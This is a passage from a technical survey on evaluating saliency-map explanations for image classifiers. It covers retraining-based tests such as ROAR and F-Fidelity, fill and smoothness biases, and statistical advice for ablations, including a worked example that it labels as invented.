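ROAR and ROAD also give maps higher scores for being smooth. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, began with two masks that don't use the classifier. Classifiers retrained on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, reached 71 per cent accuracy with a random half of the pixels hidden, but only 28 per cent with one random rectangle of the same area hidden. At 90 per cent hidden, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent. Hiding scattered pixels leaves much of the picture recognisable, while a solid block can cover the whole bird.

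They then blurred existing maps, either with a narrow Gaussian filter or with a maximum filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Over three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares, the Gaussian filter improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78. The maximum filter improved ROAR scores in 74 and ROAD scores in 76. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing alone brought its own map level with the best methods.

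Song and colleagues correctly argue that blurring can't add information about the classifier, because the filter uses only the finished map. A blurred map may still be more accurate, though. Averaging ten thermometer readings adds no information about the temperature, but the average is usually closer to the true value than a single reading. If neighbouring pixels have similar importance, blurring a noisy map can improve its ranking of pixels in the same way. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias because they contain no signal for blurring to recover.

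This bias may partly explain why the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad did better. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. A fairer comparison would blur every version's saliency maps equally, or compare each version with random blocks of similar shape.

### Testing masks on many other classifiers

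Żołna and colleagues tested their masks on 37 ImageNet classifiers without retraining the classifiers on masked images. Some masks came from a masker trained against a fixed ResNet-50 and others from one trained against changing classifiers, as in later experiments by Phang and colleagues. The masks marked about half of each image on average.

When the test kept only the marked region, all the classifiers did better with masks from the changing classifiers than with masks fitted to the fixed network. When it hid that region, most classifiers failed on the masks fitted to the fixed network, which would normally suggest that those masks had found the evidence. But when Żołna and colleagues filled the holes with a simple inpainting program, accuracy rose dramatically for those masks and not for the others.

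They conclude that the masks fitted to one network were partly adversarial, so they confused the classifiers without removing the object. These masks also had nearly three times as much variation between neighbouring pixels as the smoother masks, which is consistent with scattered holes. Such holes are easy to inpaint, so the recovery also shows that much of the evidence was never hidden. The smoother masks weren't made for the fixed ResNet-50 alone, so they don't necessarily explain it better.

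### Fine-tuning once on random masks

Training on random masks brings masked images into the classifier's training distribution without linking mask shape to class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original classifier on images with random pixels or patches removed, up to a share $\beta$ of the image. Researchers can then use that one copy to evaluate every explanation method.

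The test doesn't hide all the marked pixels. If a map marks the top $s$ of $d$ pixels, it hides a random fraction of them,

$$\alpha=\min\Big(\alpha_0,\frac{\beta d}{s}\Big)$$

and averages the fall in accuracy over many random draws. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 per cent, the map marks 40 per cent of the image, and the researcher chooses $\alpha_0=0.5$. Half the marked pixels would be 20 per cent of the image, so the limit lowers $\alpha$ to 0.25. The hidden share then stays within the range seen in fine-tuning, though its arrangement may not. If the marked region is small and $\alpha$ is close to 1, the test cuts a solid hole where fine-tuning mostly produced scattered ones.

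To check the test, Zheng and colleagues replaced a saliency map with noise in steps, producing six maps in a known order of quality. The table shows how well each test recovered that order for a ResNet when the test hid the top pixels. A value of −1 means the order was recovered perfectly, and 1 means it was exactly reversed. Both datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, contain small photographs.

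| Test | Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all marked pixels | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Hide a random part, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest maps scoring best. Leakage through the clean map's compact mask could explain this result, and Zheng and colleagues also suspect that some retrained networks failed to converge. F-Fidelity did best overall, but its fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. In the other three columns, hiding only a random part of the marked region worked just as well without fine-tuning.

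Adding noise makes a map both less accurate and less smooth, so a test that measured only smoothness could also recover the right order. The experiment therefore can't show whether F-Fidelity would correctly rank two equally smooth maps made with different baselines or layers.

Fine-tuning changes the classifier's weights, so the fine-tuned copy may use evidence that the original classifier, which the maps explain, ignored. Explaining the fine-tuned model itself avoids this mismatch. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text, using models fine-tuned on inputs with masked words. Its faithfulness scores varied less than those from a version of ROAR that retrains repeatedly, and gradient explanations scored better. The paper suggests that the absence of leakage and the greater robustness of the fine-tuned models both contributed. The results apply to a deployed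 model only if it is the fine-tuned version.

### Tests that leave the classifier unchanged

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) avoid retraining in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. They multiply the class probability for a masked image by an estimate of how well the image fits the training data, so a probability of 0.8 with a fit of 0.25 counts as 0.2. They use this product inside RISE, LIME and occlusion, and propose a similar correction for faithfulness scores. Because the fit is 1 for the original image and 0 for a fully grey one, the product would fall to zero in a deletion test under any map, even if the classifier stayed confident. The score would then partly measure how quickly deleting pixels in the map's order lowers the fit.

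Vision transformers can also skip hidden patches, as in the comparison by Blücher and colleagues. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares three constant fills with attention masking, which excludes the chosen patches from the network's attention calculation. But a network trained only on complete scans may respond oddly when many patches are missing.

None of these studies varies a numerical explanation setting, such as a sample count or baseline, over a range of values. Hooker and colleagues fixed SmoothGrad at 15 copies and Integrated Gradients at 25 steps from a black baseline, and Song and colleagues used the same numbers with a baseline of zeros. Zheng and colleagues varied only the noise added to finished maps. The retraining results can therefore help in choosing how to combine SmoothGrad's samples and whether to blur the map, but not how many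 samples or steps to use. Trying five sample counts with ROAR, at five shares with five runs each, would require training 125 networks per dataset, which is a serious obstacle. F-Fidelity could evaluate all five counts with a single fine-tuned copy.

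## How to design and read an ablation of saliency settings

Most of the researchers cited so far varied one or two settings and kept the rest fixed, so their results may not hold for other combinations. A researcher planning an ablation could work in this order:

1. Decide whether the question is how stable the results are or which setting is best.
2. List every explanation, mask and test setting, including the defaults.
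3. Fix the range of each setting before looking at any scores.
4. Choose settings on one set of images and report results on another.
5. Repeat methods that use random numbers with several seeds.
6. Compare settings on the same images.
7. Combine the main explanation settings with at least two fills.
8. Compare settings at equal computing cost.
9. Score some maps that ignore the classifier: random numbers, a blob at the centre and the output of an edge detector.

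### Stability or the best setting

In a stability study, the researcher measures how much maps and scores change across values that a careful user might pick, without having to choose the best one. The main result is the spread on single images. To find the best setting, she also needs a score to choose by, and her choice can be no better than that score. The most stable setting may not be the best one, as Sakowicz found for RISE's keep probability.

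*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a large benchmark that compares 17 saliency methods on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, using 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. The researchers tuned each method's settings by eye for each dataset, so that the scores they later reported would not influence the choice. As a stability check, they then varied the settings of the five top-ranked methods, and the methods kept performing well. This suggests that these methods don't rank highly just because of lucky settings. The check can't show whether LIME, which ranked near the bottom for photographs, would have ranked higher with better settings.

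### What to record and which ranges to try

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use saliency maps and similar explanations. They trace many disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see:

- the value function, which defines the model's output when a feature is missing
- the reference, called the baseline here
- the path from the baseline to the input
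- the distribution of altered inputs that the method samples
- the conservation rule, which fixes what quantity the method passes back through the network

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and a path, for example, while LRP needs a conservation rule. These five choices define what a map measures. A study that tests maps on masked inputs also has to report how precisely it estimated them and how it scored them:

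| Group | What to record |
|---|---|
| Explanation settings | The five choices above, sample or step count, seeds, layer and exact operation, treatment of negative values |
| Mask settings | Kept area or threshold, binary or soft mask, method of enlarging the map, rule for ties |
| Test settings | Fill and its actual colour, pixels per step, removal order, recorded output, units of the area under the curve |

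Published values are a good source of ranges because people use them in practice. Sample counts are best spaced by a constant factor. Going from 500 to 2,000 to 8,000 samples halves the sampling error each time, while going from 6,000 to 7,000 to 8,000 reduces it only slightly. If the best score falls at the end of a range, the researcher can extend the range but should report doing so after seeing the scores.

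Comparing settings at equal compute matters whenever one of them multiplies the work. A map averaged over six baselines takes about six times as long to compute as a map from one, so the fair comparison is with a single baseline given six times as many steps or samples. For methods that only run the classifier forwards, the number of runs is a good measure of compute. Gradient methods also run it backwards, so time on the same machine is a better measure when a study includes both kinds.

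### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher studies RISE on ResNet-50 with 200 photographs. She makes maps with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 masks and with two baselines, black and blurred, then tests every map with a black fill and a blurred one. She repeats these 12 combinations with five seeds. She can save the 500-mask and 2,000-mask maps partway through each 8,000-mask run, so making all the maps takes 200 photographs × 2 baselines × 5 seeds × 8,000 masks = 16 million runs of the classifier.

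All the numbers below are invented. They are average deletion scores, and lower is better:

| Masks | Black baseline, black fill | Blurred baseline, black fill | Black baseline, blurred fill | Blurred baseline, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.221 | 0.207 |
| 2,000 | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.208 | 0.193 |
| 8,000 | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.202 | 0.186 |

She first asks whether 8,000 masks beat 2,000 when both the baseline and the fill are black. For each image $j$ she averages the five seeds and takes the difference $d_j$ between the two scores. The average difference $\bar d$ is 0.006. If the differences have a standard deviation $s_d$ of 0.030, the 95 per cent interval is

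$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}=0.006\pm1.96\times\frac{0.030}{\sqrt{200}}=0.006\pm0.004$$

The gain is therefore probably between 0.002 and 0.010. Pairing makes this possible. Some photographs are much easier to recognise than others, so the scores themselves might have a standard deviation of 0.09. Had she used different photographs for the two mask counts, the standard error would have been

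$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09^2}{200}+\frac{0.09^2}{200}}=0.009$$

and the interval would have run from −0.012 to 0.024. She would have needed 3,600 photographs per setting to match the precision that pairing gives her with 200.

Averaging over seeds first also prevents the common mistake of treating repeated runs on one image as independent. Five runs on 200 images give 1,000 differences, and treating these as 1,000 separate images would make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to $\sqrt5$.

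A clear average improvement may not hold for a particular image. If the differences are roughly normal, about 42 per cent of the photographs score worse with 8,000 masks than with 2,000.

Next she checks how much the results vary between seeds. With 2,000 masks and black for both the baseline and the fill, the five runs average 0.1155, 0.1168, 0.1149, 0.1171 and 0.1157, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The score for a single image has a typical spread of 0.013 between seeds, so averaging over 200 images should reduce the spread to $0.013/\sqrt{200}$, which is also 0.0009. The average therefore varies much less than individual scores, as in the real experiments with one changed setting. The gain of 0.006 is more than four times the typical difference between two runs (0.0013), so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it.

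The scores are still improving at 8,000 masks, though the gains are shrinking. The scores roughly fit the $1/\sqrt N$ pattern seen in Sakowicz's experiment, so unlimited masks would lower them by about another 0.006.

The baselines give a different kind of result. With 8,000 masks and a black fill, the blurred baseline is worse by 0.124 − 0.110 = 0.014. With a blurred fill, it is better by 0.016. The interaction is the change in the difference:

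$$I=(0.186-0.202)-(0.124-0.110)=-0.030$$

She can compute $I$ for every image, like the paired difference. If $I$ has a standard deviation of 0.06 across images, its interval runs from −0.038 to −0.022, so the reversal isn't noise. Averaging over the two fills would hide the reversal, because the averages are 0.156 for the black baseline and 0.155 for the blurred one. Each baseline scores better when the fill matches it, so these two tests can't show which is better. A third fill that matches neither, such as the average of other photographs, would be more informative.

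### Why the best of 20 settings looks better than it is

Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each average score has an independent, normally distributed error. The researcher reports the setting with the best score, which is the one with the luckiest error. In units of the standard error, the expected value of the luckiest of $m$ errors is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}t\;m\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{m-1}\,dt$$

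where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $t$. The result grows slowly with the number of settings:

| Settings tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent advantage, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The best of 20 settings will appear about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. In the invented example, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 0.0021, so each setting's own standard error is $0.0021/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.0015, and the best setting's score would be too good by about 0.003. If one of the 20 is the default, the best of the others also has about a one in five chance of appearing significantly better than the default in an ordinary paired test. In practice, the bias is smaller because similar settings have similar errors.

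Scoring the winning setting on new images removes this bias. With 200 images, the researcher could choose a setting on 100 and report its score on the other 100, but the interval would be 1.4 times as wide. She could also swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two results. This uses all the images, but she may choose a different setting on each half, and the average would then describe the tuning procedure rather than one setting.

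The bias is much worse when a study picks the best setting separately for each image, as Wall and colleagues did with 11 percentiles for Winsor-CAM. Each choice is then subject to the error in a single image's score, which using more images doesn't reduce. With the spread in the invented example, choosing the best of 20 equally good settings separately for each image would improve the average score by about 0.040.

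Testing on held-out images helps rule out a setting that won by chance, but it doesn't show whether the setting won because it suits the test. If the masked pixels are filled with black, a black baseline will beat a blurred one on new images too. The researcher therefore also needs to repeat the test with a second fill.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, ran a separate design study before their main comparison. Their method, TRACE, looks for the eight image regions, out of 64, that give the highest class score when shown alone. In each of five rounds it samples masks, keeps the best fifth and then samples more often from the regions that those masks contain. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful remaining region at each step, completes the ranking. They tuned TRACE on 100 photographs and state that these results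 serve design questions and not the final ranking of methods. The table shows the effect of the number of masks per round, with higher insertion scores being better:

| Masks per round | Insertion score | Classifier runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8408 | 3,550 |
| 16 | 0.8539 | 3,625 |
| 32 | 0.8718 | 3,733 |
| 64 | 0.8734 | 3,921 |

TRACE uses 32 masks because 64 added only 0.0016. All four rows use one random seed, so a difference that small could be noise. The count of classifier runs includes those of TRACE and the greedy search, so the comparison of compute is fair.

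TRACE beat the greedy search alone by 0.033 in the design study (0.8718 against 0.8386) and by 0.025 in the main comparison on the same network (0.8679 against 0.8431). Selection bias would produce a drop like this, but so could chance, because the design study used only 100 images. A design study removes the bias only if none of its images appear in the main comparison, so a paper should state whether the two sets overlap.

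The tuned setting of eight regions did not suit every network. In one test on a different network, it scored 0.5597, while another way of starting the search scored 0.5722. Gu and colleagues then tried 16 regions, which scored 0.5741. They chose 16 after seeing the first result, so the lead of 0.002 on 100 images needs to be confirmed on new images.

### Maps that ignore the classifier

A saliency map made without using the classifier can be faithful to it only by luck, so its score shows how high a method can score without explaining anything. Useful controls of this kind include a random pixel order, a central blob, and an edge detector. The edge detector shows how much of a score comes from visible outlines.

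As a control, Gu and colleagues started the greedy search from random sets of regions, which took about as many classifier runs as TRACE. The three random starts scored between 0.825 and 0.827, below the greedy search alone. TRACE's gain therefore came from its choice of regions and not just from starting the search with some regions already selected.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) used a paired t-test to check whether each method beat a map of random scores on each measure. They report testing 14 methods, though their table lists 17, on eight datasets that range from 28×28 digits to 224×224 photographs. For each dataset they used 256 correctly classified images and considered three fills: the mean colour, uniform noise and blur. In their deletion test they hid at most 15 per cent of the pixels, to limit the effect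 of out-of-distribution images.

Beating a random map is easy. With 256 images, the standard error is one sixteenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences, so a lead of about an eighth of that standard deviation is already statistically significant. The size of the lead is therefore more informative than whether it is significant.

A central blob can be harder to beat, as Phang and colleagues found with their central box. Suppose, in the invented example, that a central blob scores 0.205 with the blurred fill, and RISE with 8,000 masks and a black baseline scores 0.202. Because the two maps are very different, the paired differences in their scores might have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the interval for RISE's lead would run from −0.011 to 0.017. That interval includes zero, so the researcher couldn't claim that this version of RISE beats a map made without the network.

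The controls can also expose a weak test. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 measures to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, a Sobel filter (which detects edges) and a central blob. It used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. None of the six faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three dummies low. On ResNet-50, the random map ranked well in pixel-flipping and in Selectivity, a version that hides whole patches. A likely reason is that a random order scatters holes over the whole picture, which may disrupt the network's prediction sooner than one hole growing outward from the object.

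They also ran the faithfulness measures on ImageNet with four fills: black, white and two kinds of random value. They compared the resulting rankings of the 12 maps using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of maps in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For pixel-flipping, $\tau$ was below 0.2 between some fills, so more than 26 of the 66 pairs changed order. For Selectivity, $\tau$ stayed above 0.85, so at most four did. Selectivity was the measure least affected by the fill, yet it gave a random map a good rank, so agreement between fills doesn't by itself show that a test measures faithfulness.

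### Checking the reliability of the score

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus to test the measures themselves. Since no one knows the right explanation, they use two checks that don't require it. Scores should hardly change when a tiny alteration to the image or the network's weights leaves the prediction the same, and should change clearly when the alteration is large enough to change the prediction.

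MetaQuantus averages four numbers, each between 0 and 1. After small changes, it records the average p-value of a test for a difference in scores, and the share of cases in which a saliency method keeps its rank on an image. After large changes, it records one minus the p-value, and the share of cases in which the score gets worse. On 206 ImageNet images with ResNet-18, pixel-flipping averaged 0.70 and Faithfulness Correlation averaged 0.48. Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and correlates their total saliency with the fall in the model's output.

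A good measure would reach about 0.88 overall rather than a perfect 1, because even a good measure's p-value should average only about 0.5. If small changes only add noise with no preferred direction, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The two measures had values close to that average, between 0.50 and 0.52.

The ImageNet test ranked three saliency methods, so ranks assigned at random would agree a third of the time. Faithfulness Correlation had a rank agreement of 0.34 and 0.33 in the two versions of the test, no better than chance, while pixel-flipping had about 0.71. On MNIST digits, with six methods and a chance level of 0.17, pixel-flipping had a rank agreement of only 0.30. Ranking methods on a single image is therefore unreliable even when the test settings stay the same.

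Hedström and colleagues also used MetaQuantus to choose test settings. They ran Faithfulness Correlation with 12 combinations of settings, using three fills and four sizes of pixel set. The overall MetaQuantus scores hardly differed, although earlier researchers had found that such settings strongly affect results. Both findings can be true because MetaQuantus checks whether a measure gives consistent results under one fill, and two fills can each give consistent results while ranking the saliency methods in opposite orders. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure need not be valid.

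The LATEC benchmark contains 378,000 scores, 50 for each of 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, saliency method and measure. Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For photographs, they did in 44 per cent of cases on average, with 100 per cent for expected gradients and zero for occlusion.

The individual ranks suggest that test settings cause part of this. Among 17 methods, occlusion came 3rd when the test hid regions and 16th in pixel-flipping, as one might expect of a coarse map. Integrated Gradients came 1st in the deletion test and 10th in pixel-flipping. Both tests hide the highest-ranked pixels first, so the gap probably comes from differences in the fill, the step size or another implementation detail.

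Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately under each measure, then reporting the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. The standard deviation shows how much a method's ranks vary, which an average such as Wickstrøm and colleagues' mean resilience rank leaves out. For example, a method that always ranks 8th and one that alternates between 1st and 15th have the same average, but only the first result helps much in choosing a method.

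The two large benchmarks gave different results on whether findings carry over to new data. Gevaert and colleagues found that scores varied a great deal between datasets and advise recomputing them for each use. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks of the same kind, with exceptions for Grad-CAM methods and LRP. This difference may arise because Gevaert and colleagues included both tiny digits and full photographs, while Klein and colleagues limit their advice to data that are not too different. Neither benchmark systematically varied explanation settings for all its methods, so a setting tuned on one dataset needs at least a small check on the next.

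### Reading the results

The table lists common patterns and what each allows a researcher to say:

| Pattern | What the researcher can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A plateau as samples increase | More samples don't change the average by more than a stated amount, up to the largest count tried | Whether single maps have settled, and whether the map is faithful |
| A steady trend across the range | The direction of the effect over that range, with these test settings | Where the best value lies, since it may be outside the range |
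| A reversal between fills | Which setting wins under each fill | Which setting is more faithful |
| Stable averages with unstable individual maps | The average is precise enough to compare settings over a dataset | Whether one run can explain one image |
| A control map scores as well as the method | This test gives no evidence that the map reflects the classifier | Whether a better test would find a difference |

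Researchers often claim a plateau too soon. A difference may fail to reach significance only because the study had too few images. Suppose two mask counts in the invented example differ by 0.001. With 200 images, the interval runs from −0.003 to 0.005, so a gain of 0.005 is still possible, which is larger than RISE's published lead over LIME on VGG-16.

The researcher should decide beforehand how small a difference she needs to rule out. To estimate a paired difference to within $\pm h$, she needs about

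$$n=\Big(\frac{1.96\,s_d}{h}\Big)^2$$

images, where a pilot run supplies $s_d$. With $s_d=0.030$ and $h=0.002$, that is about 860 photographs. Extra seeds can't replace them, because repeated runs reduce only the random part of $s_d$ and leave the real differences between images.
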